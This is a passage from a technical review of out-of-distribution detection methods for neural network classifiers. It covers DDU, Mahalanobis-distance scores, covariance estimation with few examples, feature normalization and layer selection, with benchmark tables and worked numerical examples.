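| DDU | Spectral normalization | −0.30 |
| SNGP | Spectral normalization | 0.58 |
| MIR | Reconstructing the input from the features | 0.76 |

For DDU, regularization strength was only weakly linked to the quality of the uncertainty estimates. For DUQ, a heavier gradient penalty was strongly associated with worse estimates. Only MIR, which also fits a density to the features, clearly benefited from stronger regularization. Postels and colleagues also found that the distance constraints had no clear effect on OOD detection with Fashion-MNIST and Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters, as the OOD data. They suspect this is because the constraints rely on Euclidean distance between pixels.

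The choice of network may also explain DDU's result. It was a plain network with three hidden layers of 100 units, and its description mentions no residual connections, which Postels and colleagues themselves say spectral normalization requires. Without them, there is no lower bound to enforce, and tightening the limit would only make the features smoother. This experiment is therefore a poor test of how DDU is supposed to work.

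Their CIFAR-10 experiment did use a residual network, but DDU's AUROC against SVHN was only 0.663, compared with 0.979 in the original study. MIR reached 0.916, so a density could work in this setting, and an ensemble reached 0.937. Compared with the original networks, these had fewer features (100) and a looser limit (7), were trained with dropout, and classified 88.4% of CIFAR-10 images correctly instead of 96.0%. Trained on CIFAR-100, the same implementation of DDU scored 0.809 against SVHN, above the ensemble's 0.741. Both studies averaged several runs, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap on CIFAR-10. DDU's performance seems to depend heavily on how the network is trained, even with spectral normalization.

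### The 2026 benchmark

The more recent *probly* benchmark (November 2026) groups the OOD sets by how closely they resemble the training data and averages the AUROC within each group.

| Training set | OOD inputs | Plain network | DDU | DUQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 0.872 | 0.899 | 0.857 |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 0.912 | 0.935 | 0.902 |
| ImageNet | near | 0.777 | 0.681 | |
| ImageNet | far | 0.779 | 0.798 | |

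On CIFAR-10, DDU ranks ahead of the plain network and DUQ ranks behind it, as in Mukhoti and colleagues' results. DDU leads by 0.027 on near-OOD inputs and 0.023 on far-OOD inputs, similar to its lead in most of their CIFAR-10 tests.

In the ImageNet experiment, which used a ResNet-50, DDU was slightly ahead of the plain network on the far-OOD sets, iNaturalist (photographs of plants and animals) and Textures. The near-OOD sets, SSB-hard and NINCO, contain objects that are also outside ImageNet's classes but harder to distinguish from them. DDU did worse on these sets, misordering 32% of the pairs compared with 22% for the plain network.

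This pattern resembles the density score without normalization on CIFAR-100, which beat softmax entropy on the very different SVHN images but lost to it on Tiny-ImageNet. One possible reason is that normalization had little effect on the ImageNet network. Spectral normalization shapes features during training, so a backbone that starts from ordinary pretrained weights may already have discarded the details that separate near-OOD objects from familiar ones. Applying it afterwards would not restore those details unless the network trained long enough to relearn them. Mukhoti and colleagues, by contrast, trained their ImageNet networks for 90 epochs.

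Their better result on ImageNet-O does not rule out a weakness on ordinary near-OOD images, because the way ImageNet-O's images were selected put softmax at a disadvantage. The plain network in *probly* had no such disadvantage.

The problem could also lie in the density fit. ImageNet has at most 1,300 training images per class, while a ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so a separate covariance matrix for each class is singular.

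## Estimating the covariance when features are many and examples few

A covariance matrix for 2,048 features contains about 2.1 million separate variances and covariances, and few classes have enough examples to estimate them all accurately. Mahalanobis scores and DDU's density use the inverse of this matrix, and inverting it magnifies the estimation errors.

### Why low-variance directions count most

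A covariance matrix for d features has d eigenvectors, which are perpendicular directions in feature space. Each has an eigenvalue λᵢ, the variance of the features in that direction. If lᵢ is an input's deviation from the class mean along direction i, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

D² = l₁²/λ₁ + l₂²/λ₂ + … + l_d²/λ_d

A given deviation adds more to the Mahalanobis distance in directions where the variance is smaller. Suppose two features each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The variance is 1.9 along the direction in which both rise together, and 0.1 along the direction in which one rises as the other falls. If the class mean is at the origin, the points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are equally far from it in Euclidean distance, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 1.05 and 20.

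This is sensible if the variances are accurate, because training examples rarely lie near (1, −1). But if the true variance in that direction were 0.2 instead of 0.1, the squared distance should be 10 instead of 20. The same error of 0.1 in the larger variance would only change the squared distance in its direction from 1.05 to 1.00.

### Familiar inputs that look too distant

Variance is also hardest to estimate in the directions where the training examples vary least, because part of that low variation is due to chance. New inputs from the same class vary more in those directions, so they appear too far from the class centroid.

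For Gaussian features, theory gives the size of the effect. Each of the d terms averages about 1 over the training points, so with 512 features their average squared distance is about 512. For a new input from the same class, with n training examples, the average is

d · (1 + 1/n) · (n − 1)/(n − d − 2)

The factor (1 + 1/n) comes from errors in the mean, and the last factor from errors in the inverse covariance. The table uses 512 features. Its last column gives the approximate smallest eigenvalue of the estimated covariance if the true variance were 1 in every direction.

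| Examples per class | Average squared distance of new inputs | Smallest estimated variance |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 517 | 0.81 |
| 5,000 | 571 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 1,053 | 0.08 |
| 600 | 3,572 | 0.006 |

With 5,000 examples, a threshold that only 1% of the training points exceed would reject over a third of new inputs from the same class.

A rise in distance that affects all new inputs equally does not lower the AUROC, but errors in the covariance also make the distances noisier. For a small shift away from the class mean, the gap between the distances of OOD and familiar inputs, measured in standard deviations of the familiar distances, is multiplied by about √(1 − d/n). The gap therefore shrinks by about 5% with 5,000 examples and 30% with 1,000.

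In *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022) blame estimation error for the failure to detect near-OOD inputs. They simulated a class with 2,000 features, each with a variance of 1, and OOD inputs whose mean was 8 units away. When they raised the number of training points from 5,000 to 50,000, their measure of separation rose from 39 to 154.

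Most of that rise comes from the measure itself, a test statistic that grows with the number of test points, which also increased from 5,000 to 50,000. For the same settings, the AUROC works out at about 0.71 with 5,000 training points and 0.75 with 50,000. Even the exact covariance would give only 0.76, because the shift adds 64 to a squared distance whose standard deviation across familiar inputs is already 63. Having so many uninformative features therefore lowers the AUROC more here than the estimation error does.

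### When the covariance has no inverse

A class covariance matrix estimated from n examples has nonzero variance in at most n − 1 directions. A CIFAR-100 class has 500 training images and a Wide-ResNet-28-10 has 640 features, so the estimated variance is zero in at least 141 directions. For an ImageNet class and a ResNet-50, it is zero in at least 749 of 2,048 directions. A new input will almost certainly deviate a little in these directions, and the formula divides that deviation by a variance of zero.

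In a second simulation, Maciejewski and colleagues reached this limit by fitting a shared covariance to two classes of 1,000 points each in 2,000 dimensions. The Mahalanobis distance performed at chance level, while the local outlier factor, which compares the density around a point with that around its neighbours, had an AUROC above 0.8. With 10,000 points per class, the Mahalanobis distance performed almost as well as the local outlier factor.

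A developer can make the matrix invertible in several ways, each with its own assumption about the features.

A tied covariance assumes that all classes have the same shape and orientation. Because it pools the data from all classes, it uses 50,000 images on CIFAR-100 instead of 500 per class, and estimation error raises the squared distances of new inputs by only about 1%. But if two equally common classes have standard deviations of 1 and 3 along some direction, their pooled variance is 5. An input 3 units from its class mean in that direction then gets a squared distance of 1.8 in either class, although it is unusual in the first and ordinary in the second. *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (Graf, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used a tied covariance to detect unknown abnormalities in mouse liver tissue. The scores differed so much between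 tissue types that it set a separate threshold for each.

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, consider the assumption implausible for softmax classifiers. Softmax separates classes largely by the angle of their features, so each class tends to spread along its own ray from the origin. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, propose rescaling features to unit length, which removes the spread along these rays.

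A diagonal covariance keeps each feature's variance and assumes that features are uncorrelated. It needs only d numbers per class, but it would give both points in the earlier example a squared distance of 2, so the distance would not show that (1, −1) is unusual.

Adding a constant ε to the diagonal of the covariance raises every eigenvalue by ε, so no direction can have a weight above 1/ε. This assumes that variances smaller than ε are not meaningful. The right ε depends on the scale of the features.

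Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, named after two statisticians, mixes the estimated matrix S with a sphere of the same average variance v:

Σ = (1 − ρ) · S + ρ · v · I

Shrinkage mixes the sample covariance with a spherical covariance of variance v, and calculates the mixing weight ρ from the data to minimize the expected squared error of the resulting matrix. If v is 1 and ρ is 0.1, an eigenvalue of 10 becomes 9.1 and one of 0.01 becomes 0.109. The low-variance direction's weight in the distance, which is the inverse of its eigenvalue, therefore falls from 100 to about 9, while the weight of the high-variance direction hardly changes. The method assumes that a sphere is a reasonable guess where data are scarce, and the best ρ for estimating the matrix may not be the best for detecting OOD inputs.

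Projection onto the leading components keeps only the directions of greatest variance. It assumes that unfamiliar inputs differ from familiar ones in those directions.

### The constant in DDU's code

Mukhoti and colleagues' published algorithm for DDU includes none of these remedies, but they could not have obtained their results on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with separate covariances without one. Fortuna's version of DDU's code adds a constant to the diagonal of each covariance matrix, chosen from twelve candidates listed in increasing order: zero, the smallest normal positive number in double precision, and the powers of ten from 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.1. The order suggests that the code uses the first one that makes the matrix invertible. DDU's own release probably works the same way, though its constants may differ.

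The choice of constant can change what the score measures. Suppose a new CIFAR-100 image deviates by 0.01 in each of the 141 directions without estimated variance. With a constant of 10⁻⁶, each direction adds 100 to the squared distance. The total of 14,100 is far more than the other 499 directions usually add, so the density depends mostly on how far the features lie outside the subspace that contains the class's training examples. With a constant of 0.1, the same deviations add only 0.14 in total and barely affect the score. This sensitivity to the constant may help explain why DDU's advantage was less regular on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, and why it did poorly on near-OOD images in the ImageNet benchmark.

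### Comparing the remedies

Maciejewski and colleagues compared several covariances on features from a ResNet-101 trained on CIFAR-10 and a DenseNet-169 trained on CIFAR-100. The table gives AUROCs.

| Training set and OOD set | Separate | Tied | Diagonal | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.893 | 0.911 | 0.866 | 0.930 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.859 | 0.782 | 0.863 | 0.874 |
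| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 0.813 | 0.818 | 0.859 | 0.752 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.694 | 0.657 | 0.698 | 0.733 |

Euclidean distance, which needs no covariance, did best in three of the four tests. The tied covariance did worst on both near-OOD pairs. The tests covered only two networks, and the separate covariances for CIFAR-100 were singular, so the scores computed from them depend on how the software handled the missing inverse.

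Tying the covariances reduced the gap between training and test images. On CIFAR-10, a test statistic for this gap averaged 40 with separate covariances and about 9 with a tied one. It was also about 9 with Euclidean distance, which uses no covariance, so the remaining gap must have another cause, and a better covariance estimate cannot remove it. The network probably maps the images it trained on closer to their class means.

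### Which directions carry the signal

Projection would be a poor choice for separating CIFAR-10 from SVHN. Kamoi and Kobayashi fitted a single Gaussian to all the features of a CIFAR-10 network, ignoring the labels, and sorted its 512 directions by variance. A classifier using only the nine with the highest variance was 94.1% accurate, the same as with all 512, while one using the other 503 was 20.5% accurate. Nine directions can be enough because the means of ten classes span at most nine dimensions. But the Mahalanobis distance in the other 503 directions separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of 0.939, as high as in all 512.

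The usual distance, with class means and a tied covariance, gave a similar result. Its AUROC was 0.881 when computed from the nine directions of greatest within-class variance and 0.941 when computed from the other 503. The distance therefore detected house numbers mainly through information of little use for classification. This undermines the original justification for the score, which Lee and colleagues derived from a classifier.

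If so, the distance should complement softmax-based scores, and Kamoi and Kobayashi found that it did. They trained a DenseNet on CIFAR-100 and used Tiny-ImageNet as OOD data, which they had not used for tuning. The full 2018 Mahalanobis method scored 0.719 and ODIN scored 0.682, while ODIN combined with the label-free distance scored 0.863.

Near-OOD inputs can show the opposite pattern. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, trained a Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as OOD data. In the 120 directions of greatest variance, the CIFAR-10 images deviated more than the CIFAR-100 images. In the remaining directions, both deviated by about the same amount, which added noise to the total distance. Using only the top 76 directions instead of all of them raised the AUROC from 0.750 to 0.797. The label-free distance that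 worked well for SVHN had an AUROC of only 0.529.

A plausible reason is that house numbers differ from the CIFAR photographs in both style and content, while the two CIFAR datasets differ mainly in which objects they show. A developer who does not know what kind of unfamiliar input to expect therefore cannot know which directions to keep. Ren and colleagues found the value 76 by trying every possible value on the OOD data.

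Projection may still help other scores. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) projected features onto leading components before computing a wide range of scores. Using one projection for all classes improved many scores on convolutional networks. For fine-tuned vision transformers, using a separate projection for each predicted class worked better.

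### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Ren and colleagues proposed a correction that keeps every direction. They fit the usual class means and tied covariance, and then a second Gaussian to all the training features without labels, with mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀. The relative distance to class c is

RMD_c(z) = D_c²(z) − D₀²(z), where D₀²(z) = (z − μ₀)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (z − μ₀).

The uncertainty score is the smallest value over the classes. Apart from a constant and a factor of ½, it is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio comparing how well the best class fits the features with how well the training data as a whole fit them.

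If all classes have the same mean along some direction, the class Gaussian and the label-free Gaussian have nearly the same mean and variance there, so their terms cancel. If the class means differ, the label-free Gaussian is wider than a single class, and the terms don't fully cancel. Estimation errors should largely cancel too, because both covariances come from the same training features. When one underestimates the variance in a direction where the class means are the same, the other does as well.

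Ren and colleagues illustrated this with a simulation of 1,024 features. On the first feature, the two classes had means of −1 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the OOD inputs had means of −3 and 3. The other 1,023 features were noise with the same distribution for all inputs. On average, the first feature adds about 1 to a familiar input's squared distance and 65 to an OOD input's. The other features together add about 1,023 to both, with a standard deviation of 45, which obscures much of the difference, and the AUROC was 0.83. The label-free Gaussian has a variance of about 1.06 on the first feature. Subtracting its distance leaves averages of about 0 for familiar inputs and 56 for OOD inputs, while the noise from the other features nearly cancels, and the AUROC rose to 1.

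The gains on real data depended on how the network was trained. Ren and colleagues used the CIFAR datasets, short DNA sequences from known and unknown classes of bacteria, and CLINC, a set of requests to a virtual assistant. The table gives AUROCs and includes softmax confidence for networks that had an output layer.

| Network | Test | Mahalanobis | Relative | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.749 | 0.810 | 0.801 |
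| Wide-ResNet | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.885 | 0.897 | 0.893 |
| Small convolutional network | Bacterial DNA | 0.531 | 0.690 | 0.665 |
| Vision transformer, pretrained only | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.672 | 0.799 | |
| Vision transformer, fine-tuned | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.944 | 0.931 | 0.923 |
| BERT, pretrained only | CLINC | 0.755 | 0.920 | |
| BERT, fine-tuned | CLINC | 0.979 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
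| BERT, fine-tuned | Bacterial DNA | 0.559 | 0.720 | 0.720 |

For the networks trained from scratch, the distance did worse than softmax confidence before the correction and only slightly better after it. The correction helped most on pretrained networks that had not yet been trained on the task, whose features presumably contain much that is unrelated to the classes. Fine-tuning removed the benefit on CIFAR-100 and CLINC, but not on the DNA data.

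The relative distance was also more stable during training. For the small DNA network, the AUROC of the ordinary distance peaked at 0.662 after 50,000 steps and fell to 0.531 by step 500,000, while test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%. The AUROC of the relative distance rose with accuracy and then levelled off.

The cancellation removes some useful information. If an input deviates by ten standard deviations in a direction that all classes share, both squared distances rise by 100 and the relative distance does not change. According to Kamoi and Kobayashi's results, SVHN images stand out in such directions. Ren and colleagues tested the relative distance on near-OOD data, so their results do not measure this loss.

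*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) instead adjusts the covariance for each new input. With a ResNet-18, this raised the Mahalanobis distance's average AUROC over four near-OOD tests from 0.688 to 0.798. It also improved the relative Mahalanobis distance, so subtracting the distance to a Gaussian fitted without class labels does not correct every error in the covariance.

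### Why results differ between pretrained models

The distance can be unreliable even with abundant data. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, fitted tied covariances to the ImageNet features of 22 pretrained vision models. ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images, so estimation error was small. They measured the share of OOD images that a detector wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of ImageNet images, averaged over five OOD sets.

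| Model | Mahalanobis | Relative |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, trained on ImageNet-21k | 53.2% | 39.8% |
| The same, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 35.7% | 37.6% |
| Large vision transformer, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 25.3% | 26.9% |
| DINOv2, trained without labels | 33.8% | 41.4% |

The relative distance did better on average for 15 of the 22 models, again with the largest gains for models not fine-tuned on ImageNet. On near-OOD images, it improved results for 17 models on NINCO but worsened them for 17 models on SSB-hard. It therefore does not reliably improve near-OOD detection, although Ren and colleagues designed it for that purpose.

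Classification accuracy was a poor predictor of OOD detection. A BEiTv2 model classified 85.5% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 83.6% for the large vision transformer in the table, but it accepted 40.2% of OOD images under the ordinary distance.

Janiak and colleagues recomputed the scores using only the directions of highest or lowest variance and found that the useful directions also varied between models. Some models needed few directions to approach their best result, while others needed most of them. The vision transformer trained on ImageNet-21k did best with mainly low-variance directions. Detection could be poor even when familiar and OOD images had very different average scores, because the scores of familiar images could also vary widely.

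To explain this variation, Janiak and colleagues split the squared distance into two factors. If δ is the deviation from the class mean and pᵢ is the share of its squared length that lies along direction i, then

D² = ‖δ‖² · (p₁/λ₁ + p₂/λ₂ + … + p_d/λ_d).

Suppose there are two directions, with variances of 1 and 0.01. An input's squared Mahalanobis distance is about 2 times its squared Euclidean distance if 1% of its squared deviation is in the low-variance direction, and 10.9 times if 10% is. Two inputs at the same Euclidean distance from the mean can therefore have very different scores. Shrinkage reduces this difference by making the eigenvalues more equal, even when there are enough examples to invert the covariance matrix.

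Janiak and colleagues also looked for a property of the familiar features that predicts success without any OOD data. They found one in the product m · |s|. Here m is the local intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions in which features vary within a small neighbourhood. They estimate it at each point from the distances r₁, …, r₅₀ to its 50 nearest neighbours, and average the results:

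m = −1 / [ (1/50) · Σ log(r_j / r₅₀) ]

The number m is about 2 on a flat sheet, where doubling the radius quadruples the number of neighbours. The other number, s, is the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the within-class eigenvalues, sorted from largest to smallest. With 768 features, the largest variance is about 46 times the smallest when the slope is −0.005, and about 2,100 times when it is −0.01. Models with a lower product of m and s tended to detect OOD images better, with both the ordinary and the relative distance.

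The reason for this pattern is less certain. Janiak and colleagues also used the product to choose how strongly to rescale the lengths of a model's feature vectors. For most models, the setting chosen by their rule has the highest product, even though a low product predicts success when comparing different models. They note that the two relationships need not agree. They also fitted a related formula to predict how much the scores of familiar inputs vary as the rescaling changes. Its predictions had a median rank correlation of 0.54 with the actual variation, but the correlation differed greatly between models. The product may help a developer choose between pretrained models, but it does not replace testing the chosen detector on realistic unfamiliar inputs.

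## Normalizing the features and choosing the layer

The Mahalanobis distance works far better on some pretrained classifiers than on others, even with over a million training images to fit the covariance. Müller and Hein compared ImageNet models by the share of OOD images that the detector wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of ImageNet images. On the near-OOD set NINCO, this share was 58.2% for a SwinV2 transformer with 87.1% accuracy, but 31.3% for a less accurate vision transformer (84.5%). They attribute much of the difference to the lengths of the feature vectors.

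### How feature length distorts the distance

If the feature vectors of a class followed a Gaussian distribution, their lengths would hardly vary. The squared length would average ‖μ_c‖² plus the sum of the variances, and the random deviations of the many features would largely cancel. With 1,024 features that each have a variance of 1, and a class mean of length 30, the vectors would have an average length of about 44 and a standard deviation of only 0.9. In the SwinV2 model, lengths varied much more than they would under the fitted Gaussians, both within and between classes.

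A tied covariance handles such variation badly. Suppose two equally common classes have means (10, 0) and (0, 10). Within each class, the features have a standard deviation of 4 along the ray from the origin to the class mean and 1 perpendicular to it. The variances along the x and y axes are then 16 and 1 for the first class and 1 and 16 for the second, so the tied covariance has a variance of 8.5 along both axes. The table gives squared distances to the nearest class mean.

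| Input | Features | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, long features | (18, 0) | 7.5 |
| OOD, short features | (4, 4) | 6.1 |
| OOD, long features | (12, 12) | 17.4 |

The short OOD input points midway between the two classes, yet it is fairly close to both means and looks more familiar than a real member of the first class. The long OOD input points in the same direction but looks much less familiar.

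Classes with a short mean feature vector make this worse. If a third class had a mean of length 3 and the tied variance stayed at 8.5, every feature vector of length 3 would be within a squared distance of 4.2 of that class, whatever its direction.

Müller and Hein found the same pattern in the SwinV2 model. Images with longer features got larger distances, whether or not they were OOD. Artificially shortening the features of OOD images made detection worse, and lengthening them improved it. This helps explain why the Mahalanobis distance can miss even a plain black square. Images with little variation activate the network weakly, so their features tend to be short.

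### Scaling every feature vector to unit length

Mahalanobis++, the remedy that Müller and Hein propose, divides each feature vector by its length:

ẑ = z / ‖z‖

The method then fits the class means and the tied covariance to the rescaled training features, and rescales each new input before measuring its distance. It has no settings to tune and does not change the network.

In the example, normalization maps both OOD inputs to (0.71, 0.71) and the familiar input to (1, 0), almost exactly its class mean. Each class now varies by about 0.1 across its ray and hardly at all along it, so the tied variance is about 0.005. The squared distance is about 120 for the OOD inputs and close to zero for the familiar input.

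Müller and Hein tested whether rescaling brings real features closer to the assumed Gaussians. After subtracting the class means, they compared the distribution of the features along several directions with a normal distribution. In the transformers SwinV2 and DeiT3, extreme values were far more common than in a normal distribution, and rescaling reduced this excess.

In a second test, Müller and Hein measured how much the classes differ in spread. For each class, they took the relative difference between the class variance and the tied variance in each direction, squared it, and averaged over all directions. A class with 50% more variance than the tied variance in every direction would score 0.25. Normalizing the features lowered the average over classes from 0.26 to 0.12 for SwinV2 and from 0.24 to 0.15 for DeiT3. The average stayed at 0.05 for the vision transformer on which the distance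 already worked well.

The third test counted how many classes the detector's wrongly rejected ImageNet images came from. With SwinV2, they came from 634 of the 1,000 classes before rescaling and 728 afterwards. A random 5% of the ImageNet validation images would cover about 920 classes, so the rescaled distance still rejects images from some classes too often.

The table shows how the share of wrongly accepted images changed, averaged over five OOD sets.

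| Model | Accuracy | Original features | Unit length |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2, base | 87.1% | 41.6% | 26.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2, large | 88.2% | 27.8% | 18.8% |
| ResNet-50, contrastive training | 78.7% | 95.5% | 44.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.9% | 49.5% | 52.0% |
| Vision transformer, base | 84.5% | 25.7% | 28.3% |
| Vision transformer, large | 85.8% | 21.0% | 23.9% |
| Average of 44 models | 84.4% | 42.5% | 34.9% |

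Rescaling helped 41 of the 44 models. The three exceptions are the ordinary ResNet-50 and the two vision transformers in the table, whose feature lengths were already roughly what a Gaussian predicts. Rescaling helped the relative Mahalanobis distance less, lowering it from 41.8% to 38.9% and improving it for 39 models.

Rescaling also fixed the failures on artificial images. Müller and Hein tested 17 kinds of noise and other simple patterns, and counted a kind as a failure if the detector accepted at least 10% of its images. The original distance failed on 5 kinds with a ConvNeXtV2, 10 with a SwinV2 and 14 with a vision transformer pretrained on images and captions, while the rescaled distance failed on none.

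### When length carries information

Rescaling makes it impossible to detect an input whose features differ from those of a class only in length. In the example, features of (30, 0) have a squared distance of 47 from the first class before rescaling and almost zero afterwards. Some earlier methods used length as the score because OOD inputs often had shorter features, but Müller and Hein show that OOD features are longer in some pretrained models.

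Janiak and colleagues tested a compromise that removes only part of the variation in length:

φ_β(z) = z / ‖z‖^β

With β = 0 the features stay as they are, and with β = 1 they have unit length. With β = 0.5, lengths of 25 and 100 become 5 and 10, so the ratio between them falls from 4 to 2. A negative β increases the ratio.

They chose β for each of 12 transformers from the geometry of familiar features. On average, the detector wrongly accepted 37.2% of OOD images with the original features, 36.0% with features rescaled to unit length, and 35.3% with the chosen β. Rescaling to unit length gained only 1.2 percentage points on these models, compared with 7.6 in the study of 44 models.

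The chosen β mainly kept normalization from making the results worse. Scaling the features to unit length raised the share of wrongly accepted images from 35.7% to 38.7% for a base vision transformer and from 25.3% to 28.2% for a large one. With the chosen β, the shares were 35.8% and 25.3%. The best β varied widely between models and OOD sets and was sometimes negative, so no single value suits every detector.

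### What early and late layers detect

Early layers respond to edges and simple textures, and later layers combine these into parts and objects. The features just before the output layer mostly reflect what the network needs to separate its classes. A blurred photograph of a dog may therefore have unusual features in an early layer but ordinary ones in this last layer, while a sharp photograph of an unknown animal may look unusual only in the last layer.

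*Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compares the layers of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and finds early layers promising for detecting changes in the appearance of familiar objects. In 2018, Lee and colleagues found a broader advantage in a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10. The Mahalanobis distance in its earlier blocks often separated OOD images better than the distance in the last block, and this held for Tiny-ImageNet, LSUN scene photographs and adversarially altered images.

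*Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) reports a less favourable result for intermediate layers. Using any single one instead of the last layer brought at best a small and inconsistent improvement. But the experiment passed intermediate features through the classifier's output layer, which had been trained only on features from the last layer before it. The Mahalanobis method fits new means and a new covariance at each layer, so it can use information that the output layer cannot.

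In a convolutional network, the method first averages each channel over all positions in the image. This pooling reduces a layer with 64 channels on a 32 × 32 grid from 65,536 numbers, whose covariance matrix would have 4.3 billion entries, to 64 numbers. The average preserves how strongly a texture appears overall but not where it appears. For example, a channel that is 0.5 everywhere has the same average as one that is 1 in the top half of the image and 0 in the bottom half. The method can therefore fail to flag an image whose parts are familiar but in the wrong places.

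### Combining several layers

Summing the raw distances of several layers would give wide layers too much influence. If the features of familiar images are Gaussian, the squared distance has a standard deviation of about 11 in a layer with 64 features and 32 in a layer with 512. An OOD image that raises the squared distance by 30 in the narrow layer would stand out in that layer, but less so in the sum.

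Lee and colleagues' weighted sum corrects for this. They set its weights by logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. Layers that did not help received weights near zero.

Such weights can depend heavily on the OOD images used to learn them. If those images are house numbers, a layer that responds to texture may get most of the weight, and the detector may miss an unknown animal with ordinary fur. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) found that the best weights differed between OOD sets. For developers who have no representative OOD examples, it recommends a fixed configuration with all statistics estimated from familiar data.

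*MM++* (Hossain, Bhuian and colleagues, 2026) avoids separate weights by scaling each selected layer's features to unit length and joining them into one long vector. It then fits one set of class means and one tied covariance with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage. This covariance also captures how features in different layers vary together.

In the earlier example of two features with a correlation of 0.9, the point (1, −1) had a squared distance of 20, compared with 2 when using the variances alone. If one feature comes from an early layer and the other from a late one, detecting that this combination is unusual requires the joint covariance of both layers. However, joining two layers of 768 features each quadruples the size of the covariance matrix to about 2.4 million entries and increases the estimation error.

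Hossain and colleagues always include the last layer and choose the others from the training data alone. If pᵢ is the share of a layer's within-class variance in direction i, they compute

ρ = −(1/d) · Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

and select the layers at which ρ falls most compared with the layer before. The sum is the entropy of the variances, which is large when the variance is spread over many directions. A sharp fall should therefore mark a layer that compresses its input.

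This rule works as intended only if the layers are equally wide, as in a standard vision transformer. The entropy cannot exceed log d, so ρ is at most 0.048 with 96 features and 0.027 with 192. When a convolutional network doubles its width, ρ can fall by 0.02 even if the variance is spread evenly in both layers. The rule may then select the points where the network widens instead of those where it compresses.

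Hossain and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on near-OOD sets such as ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, which contain corrupted photographs and artistic renditions, respectively, of ImageNet's own classes. A system that rejects these images will reject some that its classifier would have recognised.

### Does pulling features towards class centres hurt?

Center loss is a training term that penalizes the squared distance between an input's features and a learned center for its class. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, found that it made the distance score worse, although the more compact classes it produces ought to help. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, joined pooled features from its second and fourth stages, compressed them to 512 numbers and scaled these to unit length before computing the Mahalanobis distance. A small separate network combined this distance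 with the softmax entropy and the similarity to the nearest class mean.

The table gives AUROCs. The CIFAR-100 images came from 50 classes that have no close counterpart in CIFAR-10.

| Version | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Random noise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two stages, center loss | 0.916 | 0.896 | 0.998 | 0.937 |
| Two stages, no center loss | 0.937 | 0.908 | 1.000 | 0.948 |
| Fourth stage only, center loss | 0.899 | 0.897 | 0.986 | 0.927 |

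Removing center loss raised the average by 0.012, and adding the second stage raised it by 0.010. The second stage helped with house numbers and noise but not with CIFAR-100, as one would expect if it mainly adds information about texture.

Both differences could be due to chance, because each row comes from a single training run. When Ray repeated the version in the first row with five random seeds, its average AUROC ranged from 0.921 to 0.945, with a standard deviation of 0.0085. The gap between two single runs would then have a standard deviation of about 0.012, as large as the apparent effect of center loss.

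The experiment also does not test the Mahalanobis distance by itself. The additional network was trained on 5,000 SVHN images as well as random noise, so only the CIFAR-100 column measures how well it detects a kind of image it was not trained on. Ray also compares the best version with an ordinary last-layer Mahalanobis score, which averaged only 0.679. But that score used a classifier with 87.1% accuracy, while his own had 93.1%, so the gap is weak evidence for the benefit of using two stages.

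Ray suggests that tight clusters leave less room to separate OOD inputs and make the covariance harder to invert. But compactness alone should not be harmful, because the Mahalanobis distance is measured relative to the spread of the features. Halving the spread of every class would quadruple the squared distance of an OOD input whose features stayed in place. Any harm would have to come from errors in very small variances, or from OOD features also moving towards the centres, which is feature collapse.

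However, the prototype network of Yang and colleagues, described earlier, was better at rejecting photographs when its loss included a similar term, though photographs are easy to tell from digits. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also cite Harun and others, who varied class compactness during training and found that more compact classes helped OOD detection.

### Using the distances to all classes

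The usual Mahalanobis score keeps only the distance to the nearest class. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, observed that a familiar input tends to be close to one class mean and far from all the others, while the distances of an OOD input are more even. They add the variance of the squared distances across classes to the confidence score:

S(x) = −min_c D_c² + α · Var_c( D_c² )

The distances use features of unit length, and α sets how much the variance counts. Suppose one input has squared distances of 10, 50, 50 and 50 from four classes, and another has 10, 30, 30 and 30. The nearest distance is the same for both, but the variances are 300 and 75. With α = 0.05, their scores are 5 and −6.25, so the second input looks less familiar.

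The theoretical justification relies on neural collapse, the tendency late in training for the features of each class to shrink towards their mean and for the class means to become equally far apart. (Feature collapse, by contrast, concerns OOD inputs.) If the C class means were all at a distance K from one another and a familiar input coincided with its own class mean, its squared Euclidean distances would be zero once and K² for every other class. Their variance would be

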